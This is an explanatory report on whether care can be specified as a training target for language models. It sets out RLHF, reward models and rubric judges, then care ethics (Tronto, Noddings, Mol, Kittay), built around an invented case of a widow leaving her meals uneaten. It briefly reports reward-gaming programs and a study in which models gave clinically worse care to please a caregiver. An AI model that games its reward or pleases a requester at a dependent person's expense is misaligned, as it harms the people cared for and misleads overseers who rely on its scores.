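# Can caring be specified as a training target, or only imitated from behaviour?

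## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first train them on large amounts of text and then train them further to behave as the company wants. This further training needs a target against which the model can be scored. A common target is what people prefer when they compare two answers. Developers now also say they want their models to care about people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, defines good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation" combined with practical wisdom. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI rebuilt its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including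 care. This report asks whether anyone can define caring precisely enough to train a model towards it, or whether a model can only copy what caring people do. Philosophers and nursing researchers worked on parts of this question long before chatbots existed.

In this invented case, a woman in her eighties lost her husband two months ago. A carer comes every evening to see that she has a meal and takes her tablets. Tonight the woman says she has already eaten and is tired, and that the carer can go early. The carer opens the fridge to put the milk away and finds the week's meals there, untouched.

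Several explanations fit. She may have had no appetite since the funeral, or she may dislike the meals and be too polite to say so. A neighbour may have brought round a pie. She may be getting forgetful, or she may want an evening without a stranger in her kitchen. A carer who leaves respects her request, while one who stands over her until she clears a plate overrides her wishes for her own good, which philosophers call paternalism. Many experienced carers would probably try something in between, such as putting the kettle on and mentioning, without accusation, that there is a lot in the fridge.

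Suppose a developer wants to train a system to help this woman, such as a voice assistant in her kitchen or an app that advises the carer. What should the training reward? If it rewards satisfying her stated request, the system will learn to send the carer home. It could instead reward the amount she eats, a favourable verdict from a panel of nurses who read the transcript, or doing what good carers have done on similar evenings. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage of the new Model Spec in which OpenAI warns against a model that optimises for immediate approval and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. These warnings rule out the two crudest ways of handling the widow but leave open what to reward.

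### How developers train a model towards a target

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, or learning from examples. People write good answers to a range of requests, and training adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely. For the kitchen assistant, a developer would collect a few thousand replies from good carers and train the model to produce replies like them. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the examples can be uneven in quality and variety, and that models trained only on examples often miss people's subtler preferences.

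Reinforcement learning works from scores instead. The model tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. Engineers at first wrote the scoring function by hand, and Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, collects some examples of what went wrong. In the 1990s two graduate students gave a soccer-playing program a small reward for taking possession of the ball, and it learned to vibrate its paddle against the ball, taking possession many times a second. In 2016 a boat-racing program at OpenAI, rewarded with in-game points, left the course and circled a harbour where bonus items kept reappearing. Parents run into the same problem. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her younger brother use the toilet, then discovered that she was force-feeding him water. A kitchen assistant that earned a point for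 every meal that left the fridge could score highly by telling the carer to throw the food away.

Most people can recognise a backflip, even though it is hard to write a scoring function for one. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI used this ability to train a simulated robot. The robot moved at random at first, and a person repeatedly watched two clips of it and picked the one that looked slightly closer to a backflip. After a few hundred choices, about an hour's work, the robot was landing backflips. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI soon applied it to text.

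Developers usually begin by fine-tuning a language model on examples, the order that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, follows. People then compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. The developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices so that it can score any new answer by predicting how well people would like it. In the last step, optimisation, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model towards answers that score higher. Developers use a reward model mainly because human judgments are expensive. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that it reduces the need for direct human input, and that developers can refine it with new comparisons as the language model improves.

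In the widow's case, a developer would show raters two replies to "I've eaten, you can go" and ask which is better. The raters are not the widow, so the result is what Christian describes as a third-person perspective, the response that a focus group would approve of most. The raters also see only the written exchange. Unless the prompt mentions the fridge, they will probably prefer the pleasant, obliging reply, and the reward model will learn to score such replies highly.

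### Four ways to specify the target

A specification of care would define the target well enough to determine which behaviour meets it, including in cases nobody listed. A model imitates care when it reproduces what carers do without tracking what made that behaviour good care. Developers can specify a target in at least four ways, and whether care can be specified or only imitated is a different question for each.

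An explicit rule is the plainest kind of specification. One for the kitchen assistant might be: if the client says she has eaten and the day's meal is still in the fridge, tell the carer before the carer leaves. A program can check whether the model complied. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training on such checks in mathematics and programming, where an exact match or a unit test (a small program that checks whether code does its job) shows whether an answer is correct. It adds that the approach depends on having a verifiable right answer. The fridge rule clearly specifies something, but it is less clear whether following it amounts to caring on the evening when the neighbour really did bring a pie.

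A measured quantity replaces the rule with a number, such as grams eaten, weight at the end of the month, or her score on a satisfaction questionnaire. These numbers are proxies, measurable stand-ins for something that is hard to measure directly. Developers already use proxies to evaluate their models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress and "respond with care", and reports a reduction of 65 to 80 per cent in responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. The figure measures departures from the company's own standard, not how the people in distress fared afterwards. If a developer trained on such a number, the target would be exact, but it would be unclear how far the number could diverge from care while still rising.

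When no program can check a quality, developers have used another language model as a judge. It scores each answer against a written description of a good one, often a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria. The criteria for the widow's evening might include whether the reply mentions the untouched food, avoids accusing her of lying, and leaves the decision about supper to her. The training experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 instruction-following prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria from experts. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then declined. On the 81 prompts held back for validation, the number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30. A second model then graded fresh answers, and its grades also suggested improvement but were inconclusive, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on the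 original judge.

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested that dependence by training the same small model on medical and scientific questions under five different judges. The choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in scores. A plain average of the judges' scores did no better than the best single judge, but a scheme that gave confident judges more weight and ignored answers on which the judges disagreed strongly did better than any judge used alone. Better judging can therefore help, but the target still depends on how a particular judge interprets the rubric. A judge model learned what "accusing" means largely from how people have used the word, so a target specified by a rubric still relies on imitation.

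The worry about imitation is most familiar when a model is trained on examples. Suppose the developer has a thousand recordings of evenings when good carers sat down for a cup of tea before leaving. Both "stay for tea" and "find out why she isn't eating" fit every recording, so only an evening when tea is the wrong idea would show which pattern the model had learned. The comparisons used to train a reward model raise the same difficulty, because they are also examples of people's behaviour, in this case their choices.

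Learning from examples can go beyond copying, though. In inverse reinforcement learning, a technique from around 2000, the machine infers what aim would explain the behaviour it observes, then pursues that aim. A team at Stanford used it to get a radio-controlled helicopter to perform stunts that human pilots had demonstrated. Christian sees part of caregiving in this, because the machine adopts the other person's goal as its own. But Christian objects that much care is help that nobody asked for or modelled, and that carers, especially of children, often have to refuse requests. A machine that adopted the widow's stated goal, for example, would aim for an empty kitchen.

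### Three things that people call care

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* describes care as notoriously difficult to define, even within care ethics, the moral theory that starts from relationships and dependence. Some philosophers use the word for the attitude of minding what happens to someone. Michael Slote, for instance, equates care with a motivational attitude of empathy.

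Others use "care" to mean the practice of meeting needs. Joan Tronto and Berenice Fisher count as care everything people do to maintain and repair their world so as to live in it as well as possible, and critics complain that this includes nearly every human activity. Daniel Engster limits care to helping people meet vital biological needs, develop or maintain basic capabilities, and avoid needless suffering. Diemut Bubeck has a still stricter definition, in which care meets a need that the person could not possibly meet herself. Face-to-face contact is crucial to it, but the carer need not feel any attachment. On that definition, cooking for the widow is care only if she can no longer cook; otherwise it is a service.

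Virginia Held, who also treats care as a practice and a value, thinks the word describes a social relation more than a person's disposition. Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney make the same point against AI developers in *AI companies are adopting 'care language'*. They describe care as a relationship that exists in trust and in small acts of recognition, and say that no technology can replicate it. They assert the last claim more than they argue for it, but one can doubt it and still accept that a relationship differs from a task done well.

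In the home-visit case, the three senses of caring don't always occur together. A carer who leaves the widow without helping because the next client is waiting, then worries about her all night, has the attitude without the practice. A carer who heats some soup and sits with her while thinking about football meets a need without much concern for her. If the widow eats the soup only to get the carer to leave, she has been fed, but there has been little connection between them.

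A training process can directly score only the practice, and only part of it. It scores a system's words or actions and any effects that somebody records. The transcript shows whether the assistant mentioned the fridge, and someone can check whether she ate. But there is usually no record of whether eating was what she most needed that evening.

Such a score can't measure the attitude. If two systems give the same replies on every evening that the developer tests, but only one of them minds what happens to her, they get the same score. Training might still produce the attitude as a cause of the behaviour that scores well. Anthropic's phrase "genuine care" suggests that it hopes for this, whereas OpenAI's gloss, in Newsroom America's summary, describes a practice: attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant norms, and doing work that people can rely on. Geoffrey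 Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, asks for the attitude itself. He holds that people must make superintelligent AI care about them more than it cares about itself. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) aims to translate that demand into operational statements and theorems. Any such translation has to replace the attitude with something that can be checked.

Caring is hard to specify as a relation because it depends partly on the person cared for, who is absent from ordinary training from human feedback and may not be the one typing when the system is in use. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) presents models with 450 cases from eldercare, paediatrics and veterinary medicine in which a caregiver can make the request while someone else bears the consequences. When a caregiver preferred a clinically worse option, models switched to inappropriate care substantially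 more often than they did during a neutral conversation. In matched comparisons, it made little overall difference whether the preference came from the caregiver or the patient. If a widow's carer typed that she wanted to leave early, models like these might treat that wish much as they would treat the widow's own.

*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) raises a more radical objection, that human values take shape in the practices through which things come to matter to people. They don't exist before care as fixed objects that someone could encode. If so, what the widow needs tonight is partly unsettled until somebody asks about the fridge and she answers. A target that named the right outcome in advance would then be mistaken in principle, however much data went into it. The objection might not apply to a target that described how to ask and what to do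 with her answer.

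## Attentiveness and responsiveness in care ethics

Care ethics grew out of a dispute in psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg held that people mature morally by learning to reason from universal principles, and when he later included girls in his studies, they scored lower than boys. Carol Gilligan, whom he had mentored, thought the scale was at fault. One of Kohlberg's test questions was whether a man called Heinz should steal an overpriced drug that his wife will die without. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a boy called Jake treated this like a mathematics problem and concluded that Heinz should steal the drug because life matters more than property. A girl called Amy worried that Heinz would go to prison and leave his wife in new trouble, and she expected the druggist to help if someone explained the situation. Gilligan argued that Amy, who started from the relationships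 between the people in the story and considered how to maintain them, reasoned no less maturely than Jake.

Critics objected that Gilligan had studied narrow groups, such as students at elite colleges, and studies of wider samples found more mixed results for men and women. Gilligan herself had heard both kinds of reasoning from both sexes, and most care ethicists now reject the idea of a special morality for women. Her description of how Amy reasoned has held up better than the claim about gender.

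Two philosophers took that reasoning further by looking at people who do a lot of caring. Sara Ruddick argued in "Maternal Thinking" (1980) that bringing up children develops its own ways of thinking, in men as well as women. In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings, a philosopher of education, analysed the interaction between a carer and the person cared for. Most later accounts of attentiveness borrow from or argue with her.

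Stephanie Collins, in *Care Ethics: The Four Key Claims*, summarises what care ethicists share in four claims. People should use sympathy and attend directly to the particular case when deciding what to do. They should value relationships, and accept weighty duties arising from them, to the extent that the relationships are good for the people in them. They should have caring attitudes, which means responding positively to someone's interests and letting that person's wellbeing affect their own feelings, desires and attention. And they should act intending to meet other people's interests, above all their needs.

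Collins uses "sympathy" to mean seeing a situation as the other person sees it, not imagining oneself in it. A carer who would love an evening alone with a full fridge learns little about the widow from that preference.

Many care ethicists distrust principles because no general rule captures all the details that matter. Collins thinks they overstate the point. Sympathy can pull a carer towards two people at once, and nurses who have to divide their time between patients sometimes need to put it aside. And although someone who sees a toddler drowning in a pond doesn't deliberate from a principle, a principle might still justify the rescue afterwards. This distinction between deliberating and justifying matters for specification because a rule may be able to describe what good carers do even if they don't consult one.

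### Fisher and Tronto's phases of care

Berenice Fisher and Joan Tronto made their very broad definition of care more usable by dividing caring into phases. In *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, Tronto (2016) pairs each phase with a quality that people develop by practising it.

"Caring about" means noticing a need, which requires attentiveness. In the widow's kitchen, the carer does this when she sees the full fridge and wonders why. Even simple needs can take some working out, since a crying baby may want a bottle or only to be held. Next, someone has to take responsibility for meeting the need. Tronto first called this phase "taking care of" and later "caring for". Care-giving is the work itself, which requires competence. A carer who heats soup for a client who can't swallow it safely has failed at this phase, even if she is kind.

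In the care-receiving phase, the carer finds out how the person responded and whether the need has been met. Tronto associates this phase with the quality of responsiveness. She requires that somebody check afterwards, but not that the person give thanks, since a baby or a patient in a coma can't. Checking often reveals a need that nobody had noticed, and the process starts again.

Tronto later added "caring with". Parra Jounou and Tronto (2024), in *Care ethics in theory and practice*, trace the name to a suggestion from colleagues at a 2012 conference. "Caring with" refers to care that recurs until people can rely on it, as motorists in a good society expect somebody to help if they break down. Parra Jounou lists solidarity as the corresponding quality. For the widow it would mean knowing that someone will come tomorrow even if she sends the carer home tonight.

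Tronto treats these qualities as skills that people can learn. She once stopped for petrol with her mother, a school nurse, who remarked afterwards that a woman in the queue was being abused and asked whether Tronto had noticed the bruise on her face. Tronto hadn't, but she says she now notices such things. The anecdote doesn't show how often the nurse was right, and an attentive person who sees abuse in every bruise could do harm. This is one reason the later phases of care matter, since they give a carer the chance to discover that she misread the signs.

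For Tronto, care comes closest to the ideal when its phases fit together. Often they don't, because different people carry them out. The evening carer may notice the untouched meals, while the agency decides how long she stays and a daughter in another city pays the bill. If the carer has only fifteen minutes and nobody to tell, her attentiveness has no effect. An app that reminded her to mention the food might improve her part of the work without giving her more time or anyone to tell.

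Fisher also found that people often describe caring as something "extra", such as the nurse who stops to talk before bedtime. Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, sees this as a difficulty for organisations that want to provide care, because an extra that managers require of everyone becomes routine. A developer who writes "add a personal touch" into a list of criteria faces the same difficulty.

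### Purpose, power and plurality

Tronto's own approach to institutions starts from an idealised picture of the family. Family members more or less know what their care is for, who has authority over whom, and what each person likes and dislikes. People in a nursing home or a home-care agency can't assume any of this. She therefore asks whether an institution has a clear and acceptable purpose, whether it deals openly with the power that some people in it hold over others, and whether it allows for individuals wanting their needs met in different ways. She calls this last test plurality, or particularity. The questions about power and particularity address two persistent dangers in care, paternalism and parochialism. Parochialism is a carer's preference for the people closest to her.

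She also lists seven warning signs. An institution is likely to care badly if the people in it

- think that only misfortune creates a need for care,
- take needs as given,
- treat care as a commodity,
- exclude those who receive care from judging it, on the ground that they lack expertise,
- reduce care to the hands-on work and forget noticing and responsibility,
- find that they have to care in spite of the organisation's rules,
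- distribute the work along lines of class, caste, gender or race.

Tronto's warning against taking needs as given bears most directly on training targets. She argues that any agency that presumes needs are fixed will probably be mistaken and do harm in trying to meet them. Needs change, and people disagree about them for good reasons. She describes an agency manager who hears that a home aide may have taken a little money from a frail client's dresser. But the client may have mislaid it and be anxious about money. Tronto doesn't say what the manager should do, but she says the agency needs a place where people can argue such things out, and that home-care workers should meet in paid time to compare notes.

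An inspector could check whether those meetings happen. But a well-attended meeting can still reach a bad decision about the aide, and Tronto offers no separate standard for recognizing one. Her test identifies conditions under which good care is more likely, but it does not specify what good care is.

### Engrossment and motivational displacement

Noddings focuses on a single encounter. She says a carer's first mark is a kind of attention, which she named engrossment. *Caring in education* describes it as receptive, meaning that the carer takes in what the other person is feeling and trying to express. Noddings contrasts it with merely diagnostic attention, which measures the person against a preset ideal. A carer who works through a malnutrition checklist is diagnosing. That may be exactly what the widow needs this week, and by writing "merely" Noddings allows for it. But the carer could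 complete the checklist correctly without learning that the widow can't face the table where her husband used to sit.

The second mark is motivational displacement. As the carer attends to the other person, her motivation begins to shift towards that person's needs and aims. A carer who arrived intending to finish the visit by seven finds that she now wants the woman she is visiting to be all right. For Noddings, the carer need not approve of everything the other person wants. She may still try to lead them towards something better, as long as she takes account of the feelings and desires they actually have.

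Noddings (2005), in *Identifying and responding to needs in education*, distinguishes needs that the cared-for person expresses, in words or behaviour, from needs that someone else infers. Most of a school curriculum rests on needs that its writers inferred before they met the children. A teacher who decides, while working with a particular pupil, that the pupil should learn to add fractions is also inferring a need. Noddings warns that people who act on inferred needs alone often fail to meet the person's needs, however hard they work. Noddings (2012), in *The caring relation in teaching*, calls them "virtue carers" and says that their pupils remember them for promising, "Some day you'll thank me for this!"

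The distinction is harder to draw in the cases that matter most. Noddings recognises hidden needs, which people conceal from others and sometimes from themselves. She quotes an eleven-year-old who misbehaved at school so that teachers who saw her bruises would think she deserved them and not feel sorry for her. The child's words and conduct expressed a wish to be left alone, and only a sensitive adult would have noticed her need for safety. Noddings counts this need as the child's own, but the adult still has to infer it. The widow has likewise said that she needs rest, while the food she hasn't eaten may express another need. Noddings also thinks people can safely infer a need for food in anyone, because bodies express it. The carer therefore can't use the distinction to decide which need to put first, but it does give her reason to treat her own reading as provisional and find out more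 before acting on it.

Not every want is a need, either. Noddings proposes four considerations: whether the want is stable or intense, whether it serves an end that is at least harmless and hard to reach otherwise, whether those asked have the means to grant it, and whether the person is willing to contribute. The widow's request for an early night passes easily if she makes it once. If she makes it every night while the meals pile up, the want is more stable, which favours treating it as a need, but less clearly harmless, which counts against doing so.

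A carer may decide to refuse a request. Noddings's example is a teacher whose pupil says he hates school, and mathematics most of all. She can't stop teaching mathematics, but she can put the syllabus aside for a while, talk with him about other things and build some trust. Later he may agree to work at the subject, or the two of them may decide that he could reasonably take another path. When a carer can't give people what they ask for, she tries to answer in a way that keeps them talking to her. For Noddings, even when a decision is justified, the carer also has to think about how to help the person it hurts. In the widow's case, a refusal might be small. The carer says she'll go in ten minutes, puts some soup on the table without comment, and asks whether she may ring in the morning.

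### What attentiveness and responsiveness are not

A camera in the fridge would record the widow's meals more completely than any carer could. The record could help, and a carer who ignored it might be negligent. On Noddings's account, it would still fall short of attention, because an attentive carer tries to understand what the person is going through and is open to being moved by it. Surveillance can serve different purposes, such as proving to the agency that the carer delivered the food.

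Prediction also falls short because it infers what one person needs from data about other people, much as curriculum writers infer students' needs before they meet a class. Suppose a system has data on thousands of recently widowed women and correctly estimates that most of those who leave their meals have lost their appetite. This gives the carer a good first guess, but the widow may have left her meal because a neighbour brought her a pie. An attentive carer uses the guess to choose a question, and drops the guess if her answer contradicts it.

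Empathy is closer to attentiveness, and some writers, including Michael Slote, base their accounts of care on it. Noddings objects that people who empathise often ask how they would feel in the other's place and are too quick to say, "I know how you feel." She would amend the golden rule to say that we should do to others, as nearly as possible, what they would want done to them. That takes questions and time, because even someone who avoids projecting may not know the other person well enough to understand her. Sharing the widow's grief could help a carer notice it, but it could also convince the carer that grief explains the state of the fridge when the cause is a painful tooth.

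Responsiveness differs from obedience. Noddings describes adults who insist on every need they have inferred as authoritarian, and adults who give way whenever someone objects as permissive. She thinks the best parents and teachers are neither. A carer who leaves at once because the widow told her to has obeyed, but she hasn't yet responded to the widow, because nothing the carer learned about her affected what she did.

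The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay tells a story about attention to someone who can't put a request into words. Her daughter Sesha has cerebral palsy and a severe cognitive disability, and The New York Review of Books describes her as someone who will never walk, talk or read but who has strong capacities for affection and delight. In an interview with Potma, in *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care*, Kittay recalls a day when Sesha's caregiver, Peggy, was trying to get her through exercises a therapist had asked for. Sesha took no interest, and Peggy didn't know at first what she was doing instead. Peggy had to look at her properly and follow her eyes to see that she was watching a leaf fall.

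Sesha was attending closely to something during the session, and Peggy had not been attending to her. Someone scoring the session by the number of exercises would still have marked Sesha as inattentive. Kittay took from this the maxim "Not my way, your way, Sesha", which became a heading in her book *Love's Labor* (1999). The story shows that Peggy had been trying to meet a need without finding out what was going on for Sesha. It doesn't show that the exercises were unnecessary, and a caregiver who dropped them for good might do Sesha real harm. Kittay also connects the story with the stronger claim that care is complete only when the other person takes it up as care.

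### Tinkering, against a logic of choice

Mol (2008), in *The Logic of Care*, argues that letting people choose for themselves, as a remedy for carers misreading them, often makes care worse. Annemarie Mol, a Dutch philosopher who did fieldwork on diabetes care, recalls a meeting at which ethicists and psychiatrists discussed a patient on an open psychiatric ward who didn't want to get up one morning. Most of the ethicists thought he should choose for himself, since he was harming nobody. One asked whether he was fit to choose. A retired professor of psychotherapy said that on a ward with enough staff he would send a nurse to sit by the bed and ask why. Perhaps, he suggested, the man's wife wasn't coming to visit that afternoon. The professor thought that offering the man the choice of staying in bed neglected him as much as forcing him to get up.

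In what Mol calls the logic of choice, a professional supplies the facts, the patient weighs the advantages and disadvantages and decides, and the professional carries out the decision. She contrasts this with the case of Mr Zomer, who was recently diagnosed with diabetes. His doctor explains that tighter control of his blood sugar would reduce the risk of later complications. Mr Zomer agrees to measure it five times on one working day each week but comes back with hardly any numbers in his notebook.

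On the logic of choice, the patient has changed his mind about measuring, and that is his right. Mol thinks a good professional will suspect that the measuring proved too hard. The nurse goes over the steps with him, considers whether another device would suit him better, and learns that he works on road construction. He doesn't like pricking his finger in front of his colleagues, and the mobile toilet is dirty and a long walk away. If he went there five times a day, people would accuse him of dodging work. The nurse suggests measuring once a day on five different days instead.

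Mol describes this as tinkering, in which people try something, watch what happens, adjust it and try again. Anything may need adjusting, including the equipment, the patient's habits and the doctor's way of talking. Cardol and Bal (2021) extend the idea to "collective tinkering" after studying two teams that support people with intellectual disabilities in community housing. Relatives, other professionals and local organisations also have a say there.

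Mol says openly that she is describing an ideal. The doctor in her book is a composite of several, and she doesn't claim that the clinic she studied was wonderful. Scenes like Mr Zomer's therefore make her contrast clear but don't measure how patients fare under each approach. In *Proving or Improving* (2006), she argues that research should in any case do less to prove that a treatment works and more to investigate its various effects, so that people can tinker with the bad ones.

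Her view makes care hard to specify. She holds that nobody can fix the target of a treatment before it begins, because settling on a target is part of the treatment. Taken literally, this seems too strong, since Mr Zomer and his doctor both wanted lower blood sugar from the start. But they couldn't have known in advance that five readings on a Tuesday was the wrong way to get there. Even a developer who accepted only this weaker point would have to score how a system revises its plan over several visits, including what it does after the plan fails, because a single reply in the widow's kitchen gives too little to score.

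### Criticisms and replies

Critics complain that a theory which avoids general principles and decision procedures can't guide anyone. Care ethicists reply that they reject only some principles, and Collins proposes one herself, that you have a responsibility to meet someone's important unmet interest if you can do so without too great a burden. In the home-visit case, this means the carer shouldn't just leave, but it doesn't settle whether she should mention the fridge, sit down, or ring the daughter. The reply therefore works better for deciding who owes care than for deciding what caring consists of on a given evening. Tronto and Mol would probably say that nobody could decide the latter in advance.

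The charge of parochialism arose mainly from Noddings's early work, in which people owed most to those near them who could respond to their care. Critics thought this excused comfortable people from thinking about distant poverty and encouraged favouritism. Noddings later accepted a stronger obligation to care about distant people, but still denied that anyone can care for everyone directly. Tronto compares the pull of those closest to us to gravity, and thinks it is acceptable if we are willing to help everyone else care for their own. These replies address the theory's scope, but carers still face a smaller version of the problem every working day. A carer who gives the widow an extra half hour takes it from the man down the road, and she can't tell whether that is fair just by attending more closely to the widow.

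The most damaging criticism concerns the carers. Women, and in the United States disproportionately women of colour, do much of the worst-paid care work, and some philosophers have called care ethics a slave morality, Friedrich Nietzsche's term for a code that turns the traits of oppressed people into virtues. Motivational displacement seems especially open to this criticism, because a good carer's energy flows to other people's aims and it is unclear who looks after hers. Kittay calls carers "dependency workers" and, as Careful Thinking's *Disability, dependency, and care* reports, argues for *doulia*, the principle that carers themselves need care and that society should support them properly. Tronto likewise wants care work to pay well and leave people a life outside it. These are good answers, but they add conditions from outside the encounter, such as whether a carer is paid for staying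 late, which a recording of her visit might not show even if it showed her patience.

### Conduct, motive and relation

Collins defines an action as caring if the person doing it intends to meet what they believe are another's interests. By this definition, a boy who wraps a rock in a blanket and hushes people while it "sleeps" is caring for the rock, though badly. The carer who thinks about football while heating the widow's soup would also be caring. The value of the care depends partly on the strength of the intention and partly on what the action achieves. If two people each drive an injured dog to the vet and one gets stuck in traffic, both deserve the same praise, but the dog that arrives in time gets better care.

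Noddings thinks that researchers go wrong when they score teachers on a set of observable behaviours and take a high score to mean that the teacher cares, because the students may not agree. Her objection means that a list of behaviours covers only the middle column below, though the behaviours can still count as evidence. The list also covers that column unevenly, because competence is nearly all conduct while motivational displacement involves hardly any.

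| Element | Observable conduct | Motive or relation |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness (Tronto, Noddings) | Notices the untouched food, asks an open question, waits for the answer | Wants to understand what the widow is going through |
| Responsibility (Tronto) | Takes on the problem or passes it to a named person, and follows it up | Regards the need as hers to deal with |
| Competence (Tronto) | Gives the right tablets and food that is safe to eat | Little, beyond wanting to do the work well |
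| Responsiveness (Tronto) | Looks again afterwards and changes the plan | Changes it because of how the widow took it, rather than to avoid a complaint |
| Motivational displacement (Noddings) | Extra effort, which could have other causes | The widow's aims have become the carer's own concern |
| Refusing while keeping the relation (Noddings) | Gives a reason, offers an alternative, comes back | The widow still trusts her enough to talk |
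| Tinkering (Mol) | A series of attempts, each adjusted after the last | Both of them share the work of finding what suits her life |
| Caring with (Tronto) | Someone comes every evening | The widow can count on it |

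## Whether care must be accepted by the person cared for

Suppose the carer handles the widow's evening well. She mentions the food without accusing her of anything, puts some soup on the table and asks whether she may ring in the morning. The widow takes all of it as snooping. Some care ethicists would say the carer tried to care for the widow and failed, while others would say she did care for the widow, who didn't welcome it. If acceptance is part of what makes an action caring, a developer can't tell whether any care took place even from a complete and accurate record of the carer's conduct.

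### The recognition claim

In *Degrees of Care*, Bennett (2023) calls a strict form of the first view the recognition claim. It holds that A has cared for B if, and only if, B recognises what A did as caring. The "only if" half rules out care that B never notices or never accepts. The "if" half makes recognition enough, which is hard to believe, since a swindler who convinced the widow that he cared would then have cared for her. A defender could answer that people can only recognise what is there, just as nobody can recognise a stranger as her brother. But then the care has to exist before the widow recognises it, so her recognition can't make the carer's actions care. The serious dispute is over the "only if" half, which Bennett rejects.

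Nel Noddings defines a caring relation rather than a caring action. W and X are in a caring relation if and only if W cares for X, and X recognises that W cares for X. The first condition covers the carer's engrossment and motivational displacement. Because that condition already uses the word "cares", Noddings seems to allow that W can care for X without X recognising it, and that only the relation is then missing. She says as much about a person who is too paranoid to be reached, where the carer need not have been negligent and caring has been "only partly actualized". In her essay on education, however, she takes the stricter view that without an affirmative response, nobody can call even an encounter caring.

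Noddings's reasons for requiring a response from the person cared for are largely practical. Parents wear themselves out when their babies can't respond normally, because they get no response to renew their energy. Responses also let carers monitor their efforts. Noddings would accept a baby's smile and wriggle, or a pupil getting on with her own project more confidently, and doesn't insist on thanks.

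Noddings uses Thomas Gradgrind, the facts-only teacher in Dickens's *Hard Times* who forbids his daughter Louisa to wonder about anything, as an example of care without a relation. He loves her, and Noddings grants that he cares in the sense of having a virtue. But Gradgrind is a poor test of the recognition claim. He never takes in what Louisa feels, so he fails the first condition as well as the second. A better test would be someone who attends closely but whose care is still not accepted, like the carer whom the widow resents.

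### Kittay's argument from achievement words

Eva Kittay applies the condition to actions themselves, which are "not yet care" until the other person takes them up as care. She borrows a distinction that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) between task words, such as "hunt", "treat" and "travel", and achievement words, such as "find", "cure" and "score". A task word describes what someone is doing, while an achievement word also means that a certain result was achieved. A woman can search diligently for her keys, but she can't find them diligently, and if the keys in her hand are her neighbour's, she hasn't found hers. Ryle also noticed that people know without checking what they are trying to do, but may have to check whether they have done it.

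Kittay puts "care" with "cure". A doctor hasn't cured a patient who is still ill, and a carer hasn't cared for someone who doesn't receive her attentions as caring. She means care in what she calls the fully normative sense, which she writes in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word. In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Care in the full sense is care that does what care is supposed to do.
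2. Care is supposed to promote the flourishing of the one who receives it, for that person's own sake.
3. "Care" is therefore an achievement word, and someone who means to care but doesn't bring about the result has not cared.
4. When the recipient has a point of view of her own, the result includes her taking up the actions as care.
5. Actions that she doesn't take up are therefore not yet care.

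The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, because a critic could accept the first three and still say that the important result is that the widow eats.

Kittay's reason for the fourth step comes from the politics of disability. *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability* (Kittay, 2011) quotes a complaint by the British Council of Organisations of Disabled People that the idea of people needing to be "looked after" had helped turn many disabled people into passive recipients of professional interventions. If an intervention becomes care only when the disabled person takes it up, professionals can't decide among themselves that they have cared for anyone. Kittay also holds that provisions are care only if they are appropriate, so that the person can take them up. A week of meals that the widow can't chew would therefore not be care, whatever she thought of them.

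In her interview with Potma, Kittay says she prefers "taking up" to "receiving", because receiving makes the person sound passive. She wants to separate care from what she calls maternalism, in which the carer already knows what is good for someone. A carer who needs the other person to take up the care has to find out what that person wants and needs, as that person sees it.

### Testing the argument on cases

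In Kittay's example, someone waters a plant from a nearby glass of clear liquid, which turns out to be vinegar, and the plant dies. This supports the third step, because good intentions weren't enough, but it can't support the fourth, because a plant has no view about how anyone treats it. Bennett adds that Kittay herself notices a difference between people and plants that counts against her position. A person can see that someone tried, and the effort can do her good even if it misses what she needed. If a neighbour brings the widow a casserole she can't eat, she may go hungry and still feel less alone.

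Kittay loosens the idea of uptake for unconscious patients. She tells Potma that such a patient can't take up care consciously but the body can, and that carers can treat the body with dignity. Bennett imagines a patient in a coma who develops pneumonia and recovers after treatment without ever waking. If recovery counts as the body's uptake, "uptake" here means little more than benefit. The strict recognition claim is false of this patient, who recognised nothing. Kittay can avoid that result by saying that uptake varies with the person's condition, but then she no longer has a single test for it. It is also unclear what the bodily version implies about a nurse who gently washes a dying man when the washing makes no difference to his body.

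Some patients who don't feel cared for still tell a nurse that she has been wonderful, because they can see how hard she has tried. Noddings recognises this kind of response and calls it "ethical heroism". On Kittay's argument, the nurse has not cared for such a patient in the full sense, although she has every sign that she has. Ryle's distinction allows for this, since people can be wrong about what they have achieved. But the nurse has little to check except the patient's word, which is unreliable here because the patient is being kind. The case does not refute the fourth step, but it makes the step very hard to apply.

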